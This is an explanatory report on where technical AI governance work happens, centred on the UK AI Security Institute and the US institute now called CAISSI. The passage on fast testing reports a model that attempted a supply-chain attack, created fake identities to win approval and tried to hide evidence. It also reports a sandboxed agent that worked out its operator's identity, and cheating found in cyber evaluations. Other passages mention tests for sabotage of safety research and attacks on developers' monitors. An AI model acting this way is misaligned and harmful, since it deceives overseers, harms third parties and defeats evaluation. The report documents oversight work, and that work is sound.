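# Where technical AI governance work is done and how each setting shapes it

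## What technical AI governance is and where the work is done

Technical AI governance is the part of AI governance that calls for engineers, computer scientists and mathematicians. They test what AI models can do, measure the computing power used to train them, devise ways to check companies' claims about their models, and help turn legal wording into something a company can measure. Some are civil servants, and others work for think tanks, nonprofits or universities. A government tester and a doctoral student may run nearly the same experiment for different reasons.

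*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 preprint by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, introduced the field and defined it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". "Technical" here covers mathematics, engineering, the physical sciences and related fields. "AI governance" means the processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. A machine-learning journal published the paper in April 2025.

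### What the work is for

Reuel and colleagues describe three functions of technical AI governance. One is to identify where governance is needed. For example, a researcher who tracks advances in AI video generation can predict the risk from deepfakes more accurately, and so help lawmakers decide whether to act.

Technical AI governance can also inform a choice between options. Compute thresholds, for example, are rules that apply once a developer uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model, and somebody has to decide what counts towards the total. In a conference talk, *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2025) described how this should work. Technical experts would draw up several ways of counting, policymakers would look at how many models each would catch and explain that they only meant to catch a handful, and the experts would revise their methods.

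Technical AI governance can also improve enforcement and compliance. For example, if auditors could reliably evaluate a model just by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, a regulator could have third parties check that it meets safety requirements without making the developer hand it over.

Work that directly makes AI systems safer or more capable mostly falls outside the definition, as does research on how governments use AI. The boundary is a bit fuzzy because it depends on the purpose of the work. For example, Reuel and colleagues include research on models that resist malicious modification, because such models would give governments another way to prevent misuse.

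Watermarking is an example of policy moving faster than the technical work. A watermark is a hidden signal in AI-generated content that a detector can find. Bucknall recalls that it was "a massive thing in policymaking circles" a couple of years before his talk, when nobody could be sure that a watermark would survive attempts to remove it. He also doubts that watermarking text serves a purpose, since anyone can reword a paragraph.

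The definition doesn't specify what governance should aim for. Reuel and colleagues take no position on whether the policies behind their open problems are desirable, and they note that some of the aims conflict. For example, broad access to a system can make it harder to secure. The choice of aims very often falls to the researchers' organizational home, meaning the body that employs them, pays them and answers for their work.

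### The types of home

Bucknall distinguishes two ways for governments to get technical expertise, which are to build it in-house or to draw on people outside.

AI safety institutes are the clearest example of in-house work. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. The EU AI Office is a regulator with technical staff, so the same organization studies models and applies a law to them. In China, state-affiliated institutes and academies do comparable work, and their ties to ministries, city governments and universities vary.

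Outside government, think tanks write mainly for policymakers and rely largely on grants, and a few have hired technical teams. Some nonprofits that began with alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems behave as intended) have since founded governance teams. University groups do the work alongside teaching and doctoral training. People from all these places present papers to one another at conference workshops.

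Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, also employ governance researchers. Joslyn Barnhart, a contributor to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), works on long-term strategy and AI governance at Google DeepMind. These companies matter to researchers elsewhere mostly because they hold the models.

### Five channels of influence

An employer can affect research through its mandate, its money, its staffing, its access to models and secrets, and its rules on release.

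The mandate is the law, order, charter or set of grant terms that sets out a body's purpose. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the US institute is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to assess adversaries' systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A researcher there who wanted to study how chatbots affect teenagers would find it hard to justify the project under this mandate.

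Funding limits the size of a project and determines whom the team has to satisfy when its budget comes up for renewal. UK AISI has £66 million per financial year, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. In October 2026, amid growing alarm about AI and hacking, the British government announced an additional £120 million for it, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. UK AISI also puts more than £15 million into grants for outside researchers, so a university paper may depend on government money even though the author's affiliation doesn't show it.

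Staffing covers who may apply, who passes vetting and what the job pays. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page, while non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some posts need security vetting. The middle level usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten, which effectively rules out young researchers from abroad. Technical staff get a "technical talent allowance" on top of base salary.

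What researchers can examine depends on where they work. UK AISI tests leading models before their release and gets a privileged view of how companies develop them. The US institute makes voluntary agreements with developers. Most outsiders have only the released product and whatever the developer chooses to disclose. In his talk, Bucknall showed results from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores developers on what they report. Developers averaged about 89% for reporting on their models' capabilities, 47% for risks, 31% for mitigations and 15% for impacts. He added that the impacts score may be low partly because developers have no good way of assessing impacts either.

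Rules on release determine who has to approve a publication and how much of the work is published. Some settings require publication clearance, which is approval from an employer, a government or a partner. Researchers may also choose to withhold something because it is an information hazard, meaning true information that could do harm if it spread.

### One project in three places

Suppose a team wants to find out whether a new model helps with cyberattacks. The team builds a simulated company network with known weaknesses, gives the model an attacker's usual tools and counts how many steps of a break-in it completes. The same team could work in a ministry, a think tank or a university department. The project and the three teams described below are invented, but real work of this kind exists.

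Differences appear as soon as the team chooses a question. In the ministry, an official probably wants to know whether to warn hospitals and banks before the model comes out, so the test has to resemble an attack on one of them and be finished in time. UK AISI lists almost exactly this question, how much AI systems can assist with cyberattacks, among its research areas. The think tank would more likely start from a bill and ask whether the law should require tests like this one and what score should trigger a duty. In the university, the promising question is whether the test measures what it is meant to measure, because a journal will publish a new answer to that but may not publish another model's score.

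The budget then affects the design. Bucknall notes that a statistically reliable result takes many runs, each of which costs money. The ministry team can afford them, and if it is UK AISI, it also has priority access to public supercomputers. The think tank might run an existing set of tasks a few times, which could be enough to illustrate a policy argument. The academics would care most about repeating the runs but could have trouble paying for them. Shared software narrows this gap somewhat, since all three teams could use Inspect, UK AISI's free evaluation tool.

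The ministry can try to recruit people with a background in the security services, though it may wait months for their clearances. A think tank may have only two or three people who can run the experiment, and they also have to brief legislators. The university has doctoral students with time to get the method right, but few of them have worked as penetration testers.

Access probably makes the largest difference. The ministry team may get the model before release. The other two have to wait, and when the released model refuses to help with hacking, they cannot easily tell whether it lacks the skill or its safeguards are blocking it. They could use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, but these lag behind closed ones. UK AISI found that on cyber tasks, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed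 frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A university team that relies on open models is therefore working roughly half a year behind what companies already sell, and further behind what a ministry can see. This delay hardly matters for research on methods, but it means the team cannot warn about a new closed model before its launch.

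The ministry team would give its full results to officials and probably to the developer. It might publish a version without the attack details, or publish nothing. The think tank would publish a short brief with a recommendation in time for a vote. The academics would publish a paper and release their code so that others could repeat the work, unless they judged the tasks too dangerous to share. By the time the paper came out, a newer model might have replaced the one they tested.

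### Who wrote the founding paper

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* has 33 authors, and its author list gives a rough picture of who was in the field in 2024. The count below uses the affiliations in the journal version and puts anyone with a university post under universities.

| Type of employer | Authors | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 19 | Stanford 7, Oxford 6, MIT 2; Berkeley, Cambridge, Montreal and Northeastern 1 each |
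| Think tanks and policy nonprofits | 8 | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) 4; four others with 1 each |
| Companies | 3 | Hugging Face 2, Cohere for AI 1 |
| Small research organizations | 2 | Palisade Research, Noema Research |
| Independent | 1 | |
| Government bodies | 0 | |

Universities supply 19 of the authors (58%), most of them from two universities. That count could range from 14 to 20, depending on how one classifies six people with ties to more than one organization. Four are university authors who also list an outside organization. One of these four, Andrew Trask, lists OpenMined, a nonprofit that has a research agreement with the US institute, according to NIST. Bucknall is listed under Oxford but completed the work at GovAI, and Alan Chan is listed under GovAI but also belongs to Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal.

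The dates are a smaller concern. The paper by Reuel and colleagues had 31 authors when the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university group, listed it in September 2024. Two more were added later, and leaving them out gives 18 of 31, which is still 58%.

The count can't measure where the work happens. Academics need to publish papers and think-tank staff like to, whereas a government tester may spend a year on reports that never name their authors. The table includes no government authors, even though UK AISI has existed since 2023 and now has more than 100 technical staff, about three times the number of authors counted. No author lists an institution in China either. The table describes the people who wrote down the field's agenda, and a survey of everyone doing the work could look very different.

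Counting publications instead of people would count some work more than once. GovAI and the Oxford group both list *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* among their research, and the German think tank interface, where one co-author worked, reissued it as an executive summary. Adding up the three organizations' output would therefore count one paper three times. Some people also work at more than one organization. Claire Dennis, another contributor to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, holds posts at GovAI, the Oxford group and a United Nations research center.

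### The problem of self-selection

Even with perfect counts, it would be hard to tell how a setting shapes the work, because researchers and employers choose each other. A difference between two settings may come from who joined them rather than from the settings themselves.

Suppose that researchers in a ministry publish two papers a year on average and researchers in a university publish five. The ministry may not be responsible for the whole difference, because the people who join ministries may care less about publishing. If they would have published only three papers a year at a university, the ministry accounts for one of the three missing papers and self-selection for the other two. Nobody can observe how many papers they would have published at a university, because they did not go to one.

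Hiring also makes it hard to tell how much a setting affects research's influence on policy. On its careers page, UK AISI asks for pragmatists who "track what moves decisions and drop work that doesn't". If its research influences decisions more often than academic research does, the reason may be its place inside a ministry, or UK AISI may have hired people who would have chosen decision-relevant projects anywhere.

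Following people who change jobs helps a little in seeing how a setting shapes the work. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she became UK AISI's chief technology officer, and one could compare what she worked on in each place. But people tend to move when their interests have already shifted, so the new interests may explain both the move and the new work. A change that staff did not choose, such as a new mandate for an existing institute, makes a better comparison, though one still has to check who resigned afterwards.

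Written rules avoid part of the difficulty, because a clause that forbids publication without approval binds everyone who takes the job, whatever their earlier habits. But readers can't tell from the clause how often people wanted to publish and were refused, or didn't bother to ask.

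## The UK AI Security Institute: research inside a ministry

UK AISI is the closest real counterpart to the fictional ministry team in the cyberattack example. For most of its existence, it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT employed its researchers as civil servants, and a DSIT minister was accountable for their work.

On July 22, 2026, Andy Burnham, who had just become prime minister, split DSIT's functions among other departments. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). It is still part of a ministry, but is now much closer to the prime minister. At the end of November, UK AISI's website still named DSIT as the institute's host.

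### Money, pay and staff

The institute's £66 million a year is part of a multi-year commitment. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the government's 2025 award at £240 million, which would last just over three and a half years at that rate. A New York Times article from May 2026, which also ran in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, gives £360 million of government backing, perhaps because it covers a longer period. The extra £120 million that The Straits Times reported in October equals almost two years of the current budget. With commitments this large, the institute can start projects that take most of a year to produce results.

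The institute can also pay technical staff well above normal civil service scales. Its *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which closed in September 2026, offered between £65,000 and £145,000 to researchers who test AI models' safeguards by attacking them. At the lowest level, the base salary is £39,850 and a technical allowance adds at least £25,150. At the highest, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, nearly half of the total. The institute places the job outside the pay framework for the civil service's digital and data staff because the work requires deep expertise in frontier AI.

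The employer contributes 28.97% towards a pension, but only on the base salary. Someone on a total salary of £145,000 therefore gets about £21,600 a year, when the same percentage of the total would be about £42,000. The salary is probably far below what a frontier developer would pay the same person.

The institute also hires foreign researchers as team leaders. Xander Davies, one of the misuse team's two leaders, is an American who moved to London after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. But security vetting limits this openness. Every recruit needs a criminal record check and basic security clearance, and the institute strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, according to the advertisement.

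The institute's technical staff has roughly tripled since its early days. It had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to a progress report on its website, and probably about 90 technical staff among some 250 employees by August 2025. In November 2026 its home page listed over 100 technical staff, so growth seems to have slowed, although "over 100" could cover a wide range. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, which makes sense only as a count of the technical staff. The other employees work on policy, operations and strategy, and many of them came from the prime minister's office or the national security community.

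### Who runs it

The institute has changed directors twice since the autumn of 2025. Oliver Ilott, its founding director, left to run AI policy at DSIT. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director, as Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By the end of November 2026 it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, named as the senders of the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chairs the institute.

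Since August 2026, Ilott has led the AI Taskforce, a new unit at the center of government responsible for overall AI strategy, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

Jade Leung became the institute's chief technology officer in 2024, and in August 2025 the prime minister also made her his adviser on AI. For about thirteen months, she directed the institute's technical work and could explain its results to the prime minister herself, but she also had less time for the institute, as Transformer pointed out. Leung gave up both jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The government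 planned to appoint a new adviser to the prime minister, who may not also work at the institute.

### How the institute chooses its subjects

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, sets out how the institute decides what to study. The institute prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially where the most advanced AI makes them worse. It prefers solutions that a government-backed body is best placed to deliver.

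Other parts of government help decide what counts as a serious risk. For cyberattacks, the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research to identify scenarios that could do significant harm. Its researchers then work out which skills a model would need to make each scenario possible and how much expertise the attacker would still have to supply. They write tests for those skills only after completing these steps. For ordinary crime, the institute works with the Home Office, the police and the security services.

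For one of its crime tests, the institute and its government partners wrote questions asking for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. They expanded the set by repeating and rewording the questions, then put them to a variety of models. Another model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledges that the test covers only text, single replies and willingness to comply. A model could give a substantial answer that is no more useful than a web search, so the institute also plans studies in which some people attempt a task with AI and others with only the internet.

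Individual researchers have a fair amount of freedom within these areas. According to the AI Security Institute's advertisement, research scientists pick the questions, design the experiments and own the conclusions, and they face no pressure to ship a product. But someone who wanted to study racial bias in hiring software would have no obvious team to join.

The intended audience also shapes the work. The agenda lists three routes to impact: briefing officials in Britain and allied governments, turning findings into standards, and helping developers fix their models. All three favour results that someone can act on soon. Because some of its methods and aims are sensitive, the institute leaves them out of the agenda, including all details of its work on dangerous science.

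### What changed with the name

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and gave weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of what it would work on. Politico compared the institute's website before and after the change, and Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* reprinted Politico's findings. The table combines those findings with the areas the institute tested in May 2024 and the agenda it published a year later.

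| Before the change | After the change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts as a reason to test models | Societal resilience | Relabeled and narrowed |
| Unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Public accountability as a reason to test models | Keeping the public safe and secure | Dropped |
| Cyber, chemical and biological capabilities | Cyber misuse and dual-use science | Mostly relabeled |
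| Agent capabilities | Autonomous systems | Mostly relabeled |
| Crime not among the areas tested | Criminal misuse, with early work on child sexual abuse material | Added |

Some people took the new name to mean that the UK was losing interest in catastrophic risks. Transformer argued instead that the institute was dropping ethics and bias to concentrate on catastrophe, and that the UK was also trying to please the new Trump administration. Hogarth said at the time that the institute would still take seriously the risk of losing control of very advanced AI.

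The institute's publications since then mostly support Transformer's reading, because they describe two projects that would make little sense for a body concerned only with hackers and fraudsters. The first is the Alignment Project, a grant program that the institute runs with partners. By February 2026 it had funded 60 projects and raised £27 million in total, according to the institute's blog. The second, which the institute described in April 2026, tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

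The institute also continued its research on society. Since the change, it has studied whether chatbots misinform voters, whether the wording of a question makes a model more likely to flatter the user, and how much AI raises productivity in common office tasks. Fairness disappeared as a subject, but the loss is hard to see in the published work because none of the posts listed on the blog from before February 2025 is about bias. The change of name may have ruled out future projects more than it stopped existing ones.

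### One study from plan to release: the 32-step attack

The institute's best-known cyber test began as one line in the May 2025 agenda, which proposed cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent has to carry out a whole sequence of attack steps. The institute already had more than 80 automated tests of separate skills, such as finding a vulnerability or writing malware. These are quick to run on a new model but often miss the upper limit of what it can do. The institute also had experts in hacking and AI work with models by hand, which comes closer to that limit but takes up the time of scarce experts.

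By March 2026 the institute had built two ranges and tested seven models on them, according to its blog. One simulates a company's network. The attack on it has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. The test is long because a model may be good at every separate skill and still fail a long attack if it loses track of what it has found or spends hours on a dead end.

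The institute reports how many steps a model completes on average and how often it finishes the whole attack. The two measures can suggest different levels of ability. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, averaged 16 of the 32 steps, which is not necessarily half of the work because some steps are much harder than others. In April 2026 the institute reported that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. By May, another version of Mythos Preview had done so in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, and the institute called it the second model to solve one of its multi-step simulations from start to finish.

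Going from no completed runs to several is meaningful, but the differences between the successful models are less certain. With 3 successes in 10 runs, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would split their 9 successes in 20 runs at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The second version may well be better, but these runs can't establish it.

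Evaluators usually cap the computing power an agent can use on a task, and the institute found that raising the cap changes which tasks agents can solve, so a score applies only to the cap used in the test. In July 2026 the institute also reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to check how a model reached a result before counting it. A simulated network can also be easier to attack than a real one, for example if nobody is watching it for intruders.

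### Inspect

Running tests like these on one model after another requires a lot of software, and the institute gives away much of what it writes. Its main product is Inspect, a framework for evaluating language models that it released as open source in April 2024. An evaluator can use it to write the prompts, give the model tools, hold a conversation over several turns and have another model grade the answers. Without a shared framework, each team would have to write this code itself, and small differences could make two teams' scores hard to compare.

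The institute has kept adding to Inspect. In November 2024 it released Inspect Evals, which contains dozens of ready-made tests. In August 2025 it released a toolkit for running agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. Inspect Scout helps researchers analyze transcripts of an agent's actions, which is one way to look for cheating. A separate tool, optstop, repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. This addresses the problem of small samples by using computing time on the tasks where more runs would change the answer.

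Giving away software also suits a government body, which doesn't need to earn money from it. Outside researchers can use the software to check or extend the institute's work.

### Does it work like a startup?

The institute describes itself as "like a startup in the government", with the authority of the state and the agility of the private sector. There is decent evidence that it moves quickly. In September 2023, the team that became the institute reported on its first 11 weeks, and by February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release, according to the institute's progress reports. In April 2026, the institute published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Few government bodies could hire the staff, get the access and publish a technical assessment that quickly.

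The six days are a bit misleading because the ranges already existed. Getting from the plan in the agenda to the first published results took up to ten months. The institute applies existing tests quickly but builds new ones at about the pace of a good research group.

Hiring is less like a startup's. Applicants to the misuse team can expect up to six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders, and then a wait for clearance.

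The institute can also lose its parent department overnight, which can't happen to a startup. After the July 2026 reorganization, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when they face random restructuring, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Some in the industry estimated that the reorganization could delay the government's AI plans by six months. It could still help the institute in the long run, because the minister for AI now attends cabinet and the institute sits in the department that serves the cabinet.

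Working fast with dangerous systems also has risks. In 2026, during one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute later examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people install. In August, Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* described what seems to be the same event. It said the model created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions and tried to hide the evidence, and the researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

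The institute had received some warning in April, when it put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the initial precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, a human operator's identity and some of the institute's recent research activities. The institute disclosed both episodes itself. On October 1, it described security changes to its testing environment and acknowledged that more work remained.

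The institute's place in government gets it the prime minister's attention. He reads what it sends him, and its staff work with the security services. On November 30, 2026, Burnham quoted the directors' letter to a parliamentary committee, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". But being in government doesn't give the institute authority over the companies that build the models.

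### Access without legal power

UK AISI does not approve or ban models, and it cannot order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or repair a fault. It gets models before release through voluntary agreements. Critics can fairly object that it may lose access when a model is most worrying, because it depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The institute explained in a letter that Anthropic had given no organization outside the US access to the model. Other reports claimed that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete.

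The government answered that cooperation was still working. The Cabinet Office said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier. On October 12, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country that depends on foreign technology cannot assume any arrangement will last, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported. He did not name every model under test, so it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

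A better argument for voluntary access is that companies benefit from it. Davies's team broke through the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours and told the company how. Davies says developers try to fix the problems and then report back. The institute has also attacked the internal monitoring systems that frontier developers use to watch their own AI agents. A law could force a company to submit a finished model, but forcing its engineers to discuss the weak points of their internal systems would be harder, and a company that expected a penalty would probably share less.

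This argument is stronger for finding faults than for getting them fixed. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to the New York Times, but each developer can still choose which gaps to close before launch. The institute can tell ministers what it found, but they have no power to stop a launch because of its results.

Legislation would solve only part of the access problem. Parliament could require a British test before a model goes on sale in the UK, and a company that wanted British customers would have a reason to comply. But if the US government asked the company to wait, it could launch later in Britain or not at all. The access problem doesn't apply to open-weight models, which the institute can download and test without anyone's permission.

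Ministers have talked for some time about making the voluntary testing agreements a legal duty. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, confirmed plans to do so and was confident that Trump would not object, according to Transformer. The agreements were still voluntary in October 2026. By then, calls for regulation had grown louder, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a "delicate path" between those calls and its relations with developers.

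The government is considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It wants to examine how organizations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and how to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human oversight. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". These proposals would give the government more information about what goes wrong after deployment, but the institute's early access to models would still depend on agreements that a company can leave.

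## The US institute: a testing center under changing political direction

The US institute started at almost the same time as its counterpart, UK AISI, and also depends on voluntary agreements with developers. It has had three names since then. Its stated tasks changed substantially in June 2025, and its staff tested models both before and after the change. This makes it a good case for studying how a new mandate affects an existing team's research, although some of the team left during this period.

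### Founding at NIST

The US Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was attending the AI Safety Summit in Britain (Department of Commerce, 2023). The department put the institute inside NIST, which has long developed standards. The institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, and in particular evaluate the most advanced models.

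The Commerce Department created the institute without an act of Congress, to support its duties under an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed that week. A later president canceled the order, and a later secretary rewrote the institute's tasks in a press release, neither of which required Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has since called for a law that would make the center a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

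Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. By May 2024 the institute had a presence in the San Francisco area, close to some of the companies whose models it wanted to test. That month Raimondo announced plans for a global network of AI safety institutes, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

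Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute on August 29, 2024, its first agreements with developers (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The institute would get early access to the companies' major new models, evaluate the models' capabilities and risks, and work with the companies to reduce those risks (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety*, 2024).

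### The firings of early 2025

President Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after he returned to office in January 2025. The institute survived but was losing its leaders. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had stepped down at the start of the year. Kelly left in early February, which put the institute's direction under Trump in doubt, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025).

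Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number at up to about 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, though some of its sources said there was no final decision yet.

The plan applied to probationary employees across the agency, but it would have removed most of the institute's staff. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that new federal employees are typically on probation for a year, and the institute was so new that most of its staff were still in that period. Meyer judged the institute "effectively done for".

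On March 3, NIST fired 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the number in the first reports. Sources told Axios (2025) that 42 of them worked in the offices that run the CHIPS program, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, and that none were technical staff. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave a similar total and quoted a dismissed employee as saying that two-thirds of the CHIPS staff had gone.

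The institute lost at most 31 people in that round, the number who lost their jobs outside the CHIPS offices, and probably far fewer, because NIST has many other units. If the remark about technical staff covers all 73, the institute lost none of its evaluators. But the figures don't include anyone who saw the February reports and found another job first.

### Three versions of the mandate

In June 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), keeping it inside NIST. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The charge was odd because the institute had worked through voluntary agreements. At his confirmation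 hearing a few months earlier, Lutnick had praised NIST's AI scientists and said he wanted a "light-touch model" based on standards.

In September 2026 Trump started to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. An executive order then directed federal agencies to do the same. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply. By September 30, NIST had retitled the page covering all of its AI work, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. By mid-October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

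The table compares the tasks in the founding announcement with those the center received in 2025 and those listed on its website in late November 2026.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Standards for safety, security and testing | Security guidelines, and help for industry with voluntary standards | Same |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
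| Testing | Evaluations of the most advanced models; test environments for researchers to study emerging risks and known impacts | Voluntary agreements with developers; unclassified evaluations of national security risks | Same |
| Foreign systems | Not mentioned | Comparisons of US and adversary systems; searches for backdoors and foreign influence | Same |
| Main partners | Academia, industry, government and civil society | Industry, defense and intelligence agencies, and other federal bodies | Same |
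| Other governments | Joint work with allied institutes, including the UK's | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation; US dominance of AI standards | Same |

The change from CAISI to CAISSI is almost entirely one of wording. CAISSI's mandate lists the same six tasks in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that the center now works with "NIST staff", where the 2025 version named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The new term could mislead people, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, while the "commercial SI systems" in the mandate are products that companies already sell.

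The 2025 change is harder to judge. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's primary role as "more or less the same", because it would still evaluate models, write guidance and deal with industry. Carvao (2025), however, argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

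FedScoop is mostly right about the testing, and Carvao has a point about whom the work is for. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI carried over, as did the evaluation of advanced models. But the 2023 announcement also supported working with civil society groups and developing ways to authenticate images, and the 2025 list includes nothing similar. The clearest change was in the institute's approach to other governments, which went from aligning work with them to guarding against their rules.

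The comparison with foreign systems looks like the largest addition, but the new mandate may not fully explain it. Chinese developers released much stronger models over the same period, so another administration might have asked for the same assessments. The 2023 announcement is also a weak baseline because the department wrote it before the institute had a director. It doesn't mention agreements with developers either, though the institute signed two within ten months.

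### What the center does

Most of the center's access to unreleased models comes from voluntary agreements. On May 5, 2026, it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. They cover joint research and evaluations before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* took these to be earlier deals with the same three companies. NIST more likely meant the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, since xAI had stayed out of the institute's early work with industry.

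A developer often gives the center a version of its model with some or all of the safeguards removed. This lets testers see capabilities that refusals can hide when outsiders test a released product. Specialists from elsewhere in government may take part in the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that the center convenes. Officials learn from the results what the model can do. The developer may use them to improve its product but doesn't have to.

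The center's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the May agreements also support testing in classified environments. Classified testing makes sense for tests that rely on secret information, such as one built around a weakness in a military system. A general test of whether a model can find software flaws can be public. Nextgov/FCW reported that the three companies' models would undergo classified testing, but NIST announced only that the agreements allow it.

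By May 2026 the center claimed to have completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. That is about two a month if the count starts with the first agreements in August 2024, or nearly four if it includes only work under the CAISI name. The total is a poor measure of the amount of work, because an evaluation could be anything from a day of automated tests to several weeks of work by a team of experts.

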